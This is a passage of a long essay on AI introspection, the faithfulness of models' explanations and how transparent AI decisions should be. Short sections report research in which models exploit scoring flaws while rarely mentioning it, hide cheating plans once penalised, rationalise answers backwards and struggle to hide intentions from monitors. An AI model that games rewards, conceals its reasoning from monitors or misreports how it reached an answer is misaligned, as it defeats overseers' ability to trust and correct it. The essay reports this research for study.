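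*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes the same types of features in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model with public weights. These features are in the model's ordinary neurons, so they are probably not a product of Anthropic's substitute model. Haiku also uses its 6-plus-9 feature when nobody has asked it to add. Given a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it predicts the year 1995, apparently by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

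Haiku's explanation resembles the ones Nisbett and Wilson collected from shoppers, who seemed to rely on general ideas about what usually causes what. Anyone who went to school could have predicted Haiku's explanation without knowing anything about Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through adjustments to its weights. Because these processes are separate, a model can learn to explain sums well without knowing how it adds.

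The two cases also differ in whether the explanation justifies the answer. Carrying the 1 does give 95, so Haiku's explanation justifies its answer even though it misdescribes how Haiku reached it. The shoppers' reasons could not justify their choice, because the stockings were identical. The researchers' methods differed too. Psychologists found the effect of position by counting choices, so they could not tell which shoppers it had influenced. The Anthropic researchers traced the steps behind one answer and altered them. They saw these steps only through an imperfect substitute for Haiku, but no psychologist has examined the steps behind a shopper's choice that closely.

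Some of Haiku's explanations are more accurate. The same researchers told Haiku about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right of her abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku chose disturbed vision, and explained that the case suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for pre-eclampsia were active before the word had appeared in the text. When the researchers suppressed them, Haiku suggested asking about loss of appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem. Haiku had therefore named something that did influence its answer, although this was a textbook case.

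### What written reasoning leaves out

Haiku answered the sum without writing any working. Many newer models first write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this text records how the model reached its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

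They also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

A chain of thought that omits a hint may still be accurate but incomplete, like the surgeons' lessons. Sometimes, though, the text describes steps in the wrong order. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to take the cosine of a large number, multiply it by five and round down, and told it that the user had got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which does lead to 4. The graph indicated that it had got 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer.

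Later studies suggest that a model's written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to complete the task. A model can follow a hint like "the answer is A" in a single step, so it doesn't need to write about it. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested hints that were too complicated to use without written reasoning and found that the reasoning almost always revealed them. That year, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that models struggled to hide their intentions from a monitor on tasks that required written reasoning.

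Training can undo this advantage. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks, and it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning the plans. They therefore advised developers not to put strong training pressure directly on the chain of thought.

### Noticing a planted thought

To test whether a model can report its internal states, a researcher must first know what those states are. Lindsey (2026) solved this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by creating the states himself. He recorded a model's activity just before it replied to a request such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracted its average activity for other words, which left a pattern that represented bread. He told the model that he might inject a "thought", added the pattern to its activity and asked whether it noticed anything.

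To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought and name the right concept. It had to report the thought before writing the word, because otherwise it might only have been reading its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with 50 words, at the layer and injection strength that worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one.

Weak injections usually went unnoticed, and strong ones took over the reply. After an injection of "ocean", one reply denied any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. Success also depended heavily on Lindsey's explanation of the procedure. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 replies suggested it had recognised the concept.

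Another of his experiments resembles the trick with the switched photographs. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply, and the model then described the word as an accident. When he also added the pattern for bread to the model's earlier activity, it accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activity as well as on the text. Most people in the photograph trick accepted a face they had rejected, but this doesn't show that Opus 4.1 is more observant than they were, because a stray word is probably much easier to spot than a switched face.

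*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts and two large models whose weights are public. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Three-quarters of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple".

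The researchers conclude that models can notice something unusual without reliably knowing what it is. Even correctly naming the concept may involve little introspection, because a model with "ocean" added to its activity is more likely to write about the ocean anyway. Inserting the concept's name into the model's earlier reply helped it name the concept more than it helped it notice that a concept had been added. The researchers compare the result to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, because in both cases there is a real signal that something has happened but the explanation of what it was is made up.

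Qwen's reports of its own injections are somewhat noisy. At one setting, it also claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and in 16% of its coherent replies it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than either of these, so a tendency to say yes does not explain the whole effect.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, May 2026) added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, without directly altering its internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported this as an injected thought. Asked to choose between a manipulated prompt, an injection and neither, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "neither". Gemma 3 27B also failed to tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

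They also re-examined a test in which models learn from examples to predict a label computed from their own activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, so the task required no access to internal states. When the researchers computed labels unrelated to the text's meaning, model accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

Singh and colleagues call the evidence for introspection insufficient but do not claim models are incapable of it. They could not repeat the experiment on Lindsey's Claude models, because outsiders cannot alter those models' activity. They also accept that a system might monitor its own states correctly without knowing where they came from. Similarly, the students who said "Tide" presumably knew the word had come to mind, but not that a list of word pairs had helped put it there.

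### Could an outsider have said the same?

Part of the dispute is about what introspection means. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a lenient definition, under which a model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. Google's Gemini did not meet this standard when it explained how it had written a poem about elephants. It claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not do.

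Gemini did better when asked about its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at the usual temperature of 1, the probabilities become 94% and 6% at a temperature of 0.5, and 67% and 33% at a temperature of 2. Higher temperatures therefore produce odder text, because the model picks unlikely tokens more often. At a low temperature, Gemini described its recent replies as consistent and unsurprising, and correctly concluded that the setting was low. At a high temperature, it gave a muddled, inaccurate reply.

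Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that anyone could make such an estimate by reading the text. They compare it to taking a sleeping man's temperature, then waking him and showing him the thermometer. If he says he has a fever, he is not introspecting. By their definition, introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

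Researchers asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature setting was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" when they had been asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when they had been asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second test, models were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and they did not beat chance at either.

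Nisbett and Wilson applied a similar standard to people when they argued that an outsider with the same common sense would explain a person's choice as well as that person could. The standard is sensible for deciding whether asking a model is worthwhile, but it makes introspection depend on what outsiders can do. If someone invents an accurate detector for injected thoughts that is easy to run, Opus 4.1 will no longer count as introspecting, even though the model hasn't changed.

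In addition to special access, Singh and colleagues require evidence that a model has representations about its other representations. They imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an internal number passes a threshold. The program would be reliable and would use information that the input does not contain, but it would not represent its own state as a state. Lindsey includes a similar condition in his definition and accepts that his experiments provide only indirect evidence that models meet it.

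People can decide whether to trust an explanation without settling this question. Drivers rely on a car's oil light because it comes on when the pressure drops, even though the light represents nothing about itself. Similarly, people need to know whether a model's explanation would have been different if the model had reached its answer differently. Haiku's explanation of the sum seems to fail this test, since Haiku would probably have described carrying the 1 however it had added the numbers.

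### The small part that a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to separate the activity a model can report from the rest. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they looked for the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to write that word, either immediately or later. To do this, they measured how small changes in a middle layer affect the last layer. They averaged these effects over a thousand texts because a pattern may lead to a word in one text without generally making the model more likely to write it. Apart from a rescaling step, the words' scores are given by W·J·h, where h is the activity in the middle layer, J is the table of average effects, and W converts the last layer into words.

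When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, the pattern for "soccer" was strong just before it answered "Soccer". When they replaced this pattern with the one for "rugby", it answered "Rugby". This result is partly built into the method, because the researchers had chosen the patterns for their effect on words. More surprisingly, the model also reasons with these patterns. Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The sentence doesn't contain the word "spider", but when the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6.

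Gurnee and colleagues split the activity that represents a concept in a model into a reportable part and a remainder. The reportable part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variation. Yet when they swapped in another concept's reportable part alone, that concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the remainder.

A model can do many things well without relying on the part of its processing that it can report. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. Remembering a single fact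 did not depend much on these patterns either. According to Anthropic, Claude still interacted normally when researchers stopped it from using these patterns, but it lost its "higher-order cognitive functions".

This division looks a lot like the one between what people can report and what they do automatically. But models seem able to make some automatically used information reportable on request, whereas a cyclist can't look up her angle of lean. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, Sonnet 4.5 has to keep track of each line's length. No numbers appeared among the reportable patterns while it did this, but they did when the researchers asked how long one line was, and the model answered 46. Swapping the numbers changed this answer to 65 but didn't change where the model broke its lines.

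Arithmetic also fits the comparison. While Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the patterns for 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in that order. A person doing the sum aloud would mention the same numbers. The parallel routes that Haiku uses for a single addition may correspond to what people leave out when they say they just know that seven sixes are forty-two. This is uncertain because the models are different and swapping number words often failed to change their answers.

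When the researchers suppressed the reportable patterns, Sonnet 4.5 did much worse on math problems if it had to answer directly than if it could write out its working. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold internally. This would explain why a chain of thought reveals more about hard problems than about simple hints.

The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues believe it captures the reportable part approximately and incompletely. The swaps with number words might have failed because the model handles small numbers elsewhere, or only because the method targeted them in the wrong form.

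### When to believe a model about itself

A model's account of itself has some advantages over a person's. When a model works on a hard problem, its written reasoning can be part of how it reaches the answer, more like thinking aloud than explaining afterwards. Researchers can also ask a model the same question a thousand times and change one word, whereas a shopper who has already chosen a pair of stockings can't make that choice again for the first time.

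In other ways, a model's account deserves less trust than a person's. Someone guessing at her own motives relies on common sense about people, which applies to her because she is a person. Haiku's explanation of how it added also came from what people say about people, but Haiku does not add the way they do. Developers can also change what a model says about itself, sometimes unintentionally. Lindsey found that some versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to refuse fewer requests often claimed to notice injected thoughts when nobody had injected any.

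The greatest advantage of AI systems is that researchers can compare a model's explanations with what happens inside it. Raters could not tell people's explanations for switched photographs from their other explanations, and a reader who saw only Haiku's answers could not have known that its explanation about pre-eclampsia was better founded than the one about carrying the 1. Singh and colleagues note that psychologists have to infer how people monitor themselves from behavioural experiments, while researchers can observe every computation in a language model.

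These computations are still much easier to observe than to understand, and only someone with access to the model's internals can try to do either. For the most capable commercial models, that usually means the developer. A customer who asks a chatbot why it rejected her insurance claim will get a fluent answer, but she cannot check it against the model's computations.

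## Should machines have to be more transparent than people?

If a human clerk rejected the insurance claim, the customer could not check his explanation either. He might say that the damage was older than the policy when he really rejected the claim because he disliked her tone. She would probably expect him to give a reason, but not a record of what happened in his brain. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that people should hold machines to the same standard.

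They argue, roughly, that human decisions are opaque because people often don't know what caused them and make up reasons afterwards. They add that we accept these decisions anyway if the person can justify them by what she believed and was trying to achieve. They conclude that software that helps with such decisions, or takes them over, should meet the same standard because it does the same job. It should therefore have to provide reasons of this ordinary kind, not an account of its internals.

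The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for explaining behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires. Someone who takes this stance towards a chess program might say that it moved its queen because it wanted to protect a rook, without mentioning its code or circuits. A car insurer's software could similarly explain a driver's premium by naming the facts that raised it, such as her age and how often she drives at night, or by telling her what change would lower it.

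Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation, but worry about the form it might take. In 2018, a House of Lords committee wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in fields such as law, medicine and finance, even if it was less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues think such rules could keep good software out of the fields that have the most to gain from it.

Three experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) suggest that people apply a double standard, demanding less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young's (2022) summary for the British Psychological Society, the researchers think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. The double standard may still be justified, even if people hold it for this mistaken reason.

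### True but useless reasons

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Its software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. We could describe this in terms of beliefs and aims by saying that the software "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply and "wanted" to correct it. That description is accurate, but it omits the fact engineers most needed to know, that the software relied on a single sensor.

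Some philosophers use this case to defend a double standard. They argue that people sometimes need an explanation of a machine's design, and that programs are far easier to inspect and change than brains. This also makes people more responsible for what machines do.

The case is less damaging to Zerilli and colleagues than it looks, because investigators also look beyond reasons when people malfunction. If a pilot flies into a hill, they test his blood for alcohol and check whether he had enough oxygen. So the case supports the same rule for people and machines, which is to look for the mechanism, as far as is practical, when reasons don't explain a failure. Following this rule will usually mean examining machines more closely, because they are easier to open up. Zerilli and colleagues would find it hard to object, since they agree that important decisions should be as transparent as they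 can be made without much sacrifice.

Even when a machine works properly, there may be no ordinary reasons for its output. A network that recognises dogs might rely on the brightness of one pixel raised to the seventh power and divided by the cube of another's. Nobody can translate that into a belief about dogs. A second program could still cite floppy ears as the reason, but someone would have to study the network to find out whether that was true. Providing human reasons is therefore not always easier than explaining the internals. This is probably less of a problem for lending software, whose inputs already mean something to people.

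### Familiar and unfamiliar mistakes

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, is willing to grant that AI is as transparent as people are, but denies that this makes it equally acceptable. In his view, the hidden part of human decision-making is fairly stable, similar from person to person and relatively safe, while the hidden part of an AI system's may be none of these. No human official would turn the universe into paper clips, but some writers fear that a powerful AI might, as a strange way of fulfilling its instructions.

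Hill makes the same point about discrimination. Software may discriminate and conceal it in new ways, whereas a loan officer's prejudice takes familiar forms. For instance, software might combine a customer's phone model, spelling and shopping hours into a stand-in for her ethnicity.

He would not trust new kinds of people with our decisions either if they appeared as quickly as new AI systems do, with equally varied upbringings and aims, so his objection is not that AI isn't human. If there were only one kind of AI, and it changed slowly and had been observed for a long time, there might be no relevant difference between it and people.

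Hill is right that when two systems are equally opaque, one can still be more dangerous than the other. But human motives are not especially safe, as the history of war shows, and copies of one program are more alike than a thousand loan officers are. His argument also supports testing as much as transparency. If the problem with AI is that its mistakes are unfamiliar, people could reduce that problem by observing each system for longer before relying on it.

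### Standing by a reason

People often try to live up to the reasons they give. A recruiter might say she rejected an applicant because he lacked experience, when in fact his handshake put her off. If she then hires someone with even less experience, her colleagues may call her inconsistent. To avoid this, she may start paying attention to experience, which would make her explanation true of her later decisions. Some philosophers conclude that human decisions can be more transparent than a machine's.

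Later versions of the switched-photograph trick offer some support. When participants chose again between the same two faces, they tended to pick the one they had been tricked into defending. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues gave people false feedback about their answers to political questions. Many accepted the altered answers as their own, and those who had given reasons for them were especially likely to hold the new opinion a week later.

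Many explanations of AI decisions come from a separate program that has no influence on the system it explains. Such a program might attribute a system's prediction that a prisoner will reoffend to his young age, when the prediction is actually based on his ethnicity, which is correlated with age in the records. The system would keep using ethnicity regardless of the explanation.

This difference is real, but it does not help the applicant with the weak handshake, who has already lost the job. It is also hard to know how consistent people are. They rarely accuse each other of acting against their stated reasons, which is one argument that they are consistent. But each applicant sees only one of a recruiter's decisions, so the recruiter could be wildly inconsistent without any applicant noticing.

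### What the decision-maker owes

David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argued in *Philosophical Studies* in 2023 that people who make important decisions owe proper consideration to those affected. If a parole board keeps a man in prison because of a score, without knowing which facts produced it, the board cannot tell whether those facts are relevant to him or deserve the weight they received. Even if its decision is right, the board has arguably failed to give him proper consideration.

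This argument does not depend on a double standard, because a board that blindly followed a psychiatrist's hunch would fail him in the same way, though the board could at least question the psychiatrist. The objection to the argument is that if the score is right much more often than the board, ignoring it will keep some harmless people in prison. They might well prefer a better decision to more consideration.

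*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) also avoids a double standard. It argues that opaque decisions threaten people's autonomy whether a human or a machine makes them. In either case, for example, a prisoner who doesn't know what counts against him can do little to change it. He needs to know what matters to the decision, but he doesn't need a full account of how a brain or a program works.

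### Is it enough to be reliable?

The prisoners who prefer the score are accepting reliability as a substitute for transparency, and medicine is a good argument for doing so. The philosopher Alex London pointed out in 2019 that doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. Aspirin was sold for about 70 years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain.

A convincing explanation can do harm. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often came before sudden death. In a trial of two of these drugs, 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. A doctor who insisted on a plausible mechanism, but not on a trial, would have prescribed the drugs.

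Durán calls his own version of this attitude computational reliabilism. He considers an algorithm reliable if it tends to give true answers, and a good record so far is not enough to establish that. He looks for three kinds of evidence. The algorithm should perform well technically, for instance when its users compare its output with new data. It should fit with established science and expert knowledge. A wider community should also have repeated the tests and argued about the results. He compares this to how scientists come to trust a microscope: it is built on the laws of optics, its users know what they are looking for, and their colleagues can check what they saw. He does not settle how to weigh these kinds of evidence when they conflict.

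This standard would have ruled out some dangerous software. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup to stop a software fault from causing disaster. Durán also discusses IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It was successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. He concludes that an algorithm may be reliable in one place and not in another.

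Anyone who trusts a system because it is reliable therefore has to know when it stops being reliable, and accuracy tests may not reveal this, as with the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma. Durán could reply that his standard includes expert review, but the experts found that mistake by reading the model, so his standard sometimes requires the transparency it was meant to replace.

A system can also be reliable at the wrong task. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that helped American health systems choose patients for extra care. It used the expected cost of a patient's care as a measure of medical need. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software underestimated Black patients' needs. The researchers had to know what the software was predicting to discover this, but they didn't need to know every step of its calculation.

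Reliability is a good substitute for transparency under the conditions that let people improve a wheel without understanding it, such as quick feedback. It works poorly when a system affects people unlike those it was tested on.

### Two black boxes in *Nature*

People usually judge each other by performance, too. In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that LLMs already have human-level general intelligence. They pointed out that we infer other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and thought we should judge artificial systems the same way (Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

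Vannacci (2026) objected in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to the journal that April, that only the human mind is a black box. People built LLMs and know that they work by statistically predicting tokens, even if the steps behind a particular answer are hard to retrace. He thinks this principle explains what LLMs do without supposing that they understand anything, and that we have no such alternative explanation for human behaviour.

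The two cases do differ, but Vannacci overstates how much the principle explains. Saying that Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts tokens does not explain why it answered "Austin", any more than saying that a grandmaster wants to win explains why she moved her bishop. Bergen told Johnson, who wrote about the article for the University of California, that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems. Vannacci is right, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, that our ignorance of human thought does not show that we are ignorant about machines we built, but the evidence of our ignorance about LLMs comes from studying LLMs.

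Vannacci would accept a machine as intelligent only if its known mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour. This test is unfair, because a complete description of any machine's mechanism would explain everything it does. A complete neuroscience might also explain everything people do, and that would not make them less intelligent.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a better objection in a comment on the Daily Nous report. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit is real, but not if she knows many people are making convincing imitations. Similarly, a good answer from a person is evidence of intelligence partly because we know a human brain produced it. Maudlin was writing about intelligence, but the same is true of trust, since people rely on a lot of background knowledge when they trust each other.

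### Why equal performance may not deserve equal trust

Much of that knowledge comes from shared biology. A patient can guess a lot about a doctor she has never met, because human abilities tend to occur together. If he can read her X-ray, he can also see that she is in pain. A program may read X-rays better than he does but fail when the hospital buys a new scanner.

People also have long experience of human weaknesses and have built institutions to limit the damage. Judges step aside when a relative is on trial, and banks require two signatures for large payments. Nobody has comparable experience of an AI model that is a few months old. If a machine sounds human, people may wrongly rely on their experience of humans to judge it. Johnson mentions a 2025 study in which participants judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real people.

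Liability gives people a reason to be careful. A negligent surgeon, for example, may have to pay damages or lose her licence. Liability can't deter a program, only its maker, and an injured patient may struggle to prove that the maker was at fault if no one can explain why the program failed. Transparency matters less here if the law makes the maker pay regardless of fault.

Copies of a program tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three banks wrongly refuses 10% of good borrowers. If their mistakes are independent, all three will refuse only one good borrower in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they use the same program and data, all three will refuse the same 100 in 1,000. Each bank's error rate is the same in both cases, so testing the banks one at a time would not reveal the difference. Human mistakes are not fully independent either, since clerks often share prejudices, but a faulty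 update can introduce the same error into every copy of a program overnight.

On the other hand, people can inspect and rerun a machine. A regulator can resubmit 10,000 loan applications with only the applicant's sex changed and count how many decisions change. A clerk given the same applications would soon notice the test. So it is reasonable to ask more of machines, partly because they need more checking and partly because they are easier to check. That doesn't mean every machine must explain its internals. The banks' shared mistakes should be addressed by using different programs or letting borrowers appeal to a person, because an explanation from each bank would not get the 100 borrowers a loan.

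### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act combines explanation with other safeguards. Under the Act, many systems that help decide matters such as hiring and credit count as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output, and must provide information about their accuracy and limitations. Those organisations must assign competent people to oversee them. Someone significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on such a system can generally ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is closer to the ordinary reasons that Zerilli and colleagues favour than to a full account of the system's internal workings. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk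 duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. A separate duty to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, has applied since 2 August 2026.

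## Which designs for transparent AI follow from this?

The AI Act does not prescribe how to design a system whose output people can interpret. Where a few readable rules predict as well as anything else, makers can use those rules, as Rudin advises. For harder tasks, they may have to give up some accuracy, completeness or comprehensibility. Researchers have proposed several designs with different trade-offs.

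To compare them, suppose a hospital uses an AI system to plan its drug purchases. The hospital normally orders 500 packs of an antibiotic each month, but this month the system proposes 1,500. The head pharmacist has to approve the order and wants to know whether the system has good reason to expect a shortage or has made a mistake.

### Training networks to be readable

In an ordinary network, each unit receives numbers from many others, which makes it hard to work out what it does. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models with far fewer connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

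The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code, and looked for the smallest circuit, or group of connected parts, that could do each one. They tested each circuit by freezing everything outside it at its average activity and checking whether the model could still do the task. When they froze only the circuit instead, the model did much worse. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

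One task was to close text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron responds to either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, an attention step uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value from there. That value determines which mark the model writes. A diagram of this circuit shows the model's own weights, whereas the graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku relied on a substitute model.

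Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.1 over 20 tokens, but only 0.01 over 200. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. People used the explanation to predict errors they had not yet seen, which is good evidence that it is comprehensible.

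The main drawback is the computing power required. Gao and colleagues report that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. On a fixed budget, the hospital would get a much less accurate model. The researchers also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they do not expect this kind of model ever to match the most capable ones. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, which took about a day each, and chose tasks that looked simple. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units.

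Interpretation has become more detailed, at least for weight-sparse transformers. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in these models have a meaning of their own, far more than in ordinary networks.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translator between them. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activity. The ordinary model became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A second test, on when to write a colon, had a weaker effect. If this works on larger models, the hospital could keep its accurate system and use a sparse one to interpret the part that deals with shortages, though someone would have to measure how faithful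 that interpretation is.

With a sparse model, an engineer might trace the tripled order to a unit that responds to suppliers' warnings of delays. She might then notice that the unit counts a warning twice when two wholesalers forward it. This design gives up some accuracy to make such discoveries possible.

### Keeping a readable model of the world

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that separates its theories about the world from the calculations it bases on them. One part generates theories about what causes what, in language or mathematics that people can read. The other part, a neural network, uses the theories to estimate the probability of an answer. The system has no goals of its own, and its designers intend it to explain events rather than act on them.

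Their example is Go. Its nine rules fit on a page of code and are a complete model of how the board can change, but playing well takes a large network. They expect science to be similar, with short theories and difficult calculations. They accept that the network's answers will often be uninterpretable, just as a physicist who understands the laws of fluids can't explain her quick guess about where a splash will land.

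The system weighs each theory by how probable it makes the data and by how short it is. A theory that is ten bits longer than its rival starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight, so it must make the data 1,024 times as probable to get equal weight. Bengio and colleagues argue that this preference for short theories will favour readable ones. This is doubtful as a general rule, since short theories can be hard to understand, like the one-line loop that has baffled mathematicians for decades. Bengio and colleagues also allow a theory to include a complicated formula or even, as a last resort, the weights of a small network.

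*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version, a network that assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language. It can answer a question directly or first consider other statements that bear on it. Suppose the pharmacist asks how likely a shortage is, and the system considers the statement "The main factory has stopped production". It gives the statement a probability of 30%, and puts the chance of a shortage at 90% if the statement is true and 10% if it is false. The overall chance is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%. If the pharmacist has just phoned the factory and learned that it is running, she can see that the chance should be 10%.

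That makes the answer easy to correct, but the 30%, the 90% and the 10% still come from an opaque network. The network might also give 60% when she asks about a shortage directly. *Latent Coherence* (2026) points out that such a system's answer depends on how someone breaks up the question. It cites earlier findings that language models violate even simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to 100%. Scientist AI's training is supposed to remove these inconsistencies.

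Nobody has shown that the design works at the scale of today's leading models. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers had tried the methods for generating theories only in narrow fields, with theories short enough for a small network to produce. The 2026 paper proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, but only under assumptions about how training behaves. The paper also calls for a program that turns raw text into statements and separates "someone claimed this" from "this is true", but it only lists what the program must do and doesn't provide one. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, critics doubt the approach would be so sound in practice and fear it will arrive too late to matter.

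Ruthenis, who studies the theory of AI agents, also wants a readable world model. He argues in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* that people could make an AI system safe if they could read and edit its knowledge, even if its plans and values stayed opaque at first. He expects different minds to arrive at similar concepts because the world has natural divisions. He also expects a capable system to store its concepts in a consistent format, because many of its parts have to use them. Someone who worked out the format could read all the concepts at once.

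Evidence from chess partly supports the claim about shared concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be found in AlphaZero's network, although it never saw a human game. The evidence for consistent storage is weaker. When researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it answered questions about the tower accordingly, but did not mention the tower when asked about Rome. Ruthenis suggests that researchers have overlooked a unified world model in such systems, or that only more capable systems will need one. Either could be true, but neither suggestion is evidence that such a model exists.

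A more basic objection is that a trained system may use a readable structure in ways its designers did not intend. Suppose programmers write a simulation of chemistry and have a search program choose the starting positions of the atoms, so that the simulation predicts what people observe. They hope the simulation will contain recognisable objects, such as diamonds, that they can point to. But the search program might arrange the atoms into a computer that runs a different model and outputs its predictions. The programmers could then read the position of every atom without knowing what the atoms represented.

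Designers can make some misuse impossible. For example, some image networks apply the same weights at every position in a picture, so they can't learn to detect edges differently on the left and right. But nobody knows how to guarantee that a statement about "factory output" always refers to factory output. If the hospital's system gets better forecasts by using that statement to track prices, the pharmacist will read a clear sentence and misunderstand it. Bengio and colleagues accept that wording alone can't determine what a statement means, and want the surrounding evidence to determine it.

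Even if the statements keep their meaning, this design relaxes completeness, because people can read the theories but not all the reasoning that connects them to an answer. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio also accepts that the system may withhold some of what it knows, but argues that it will not lie.

### Reading only the goals

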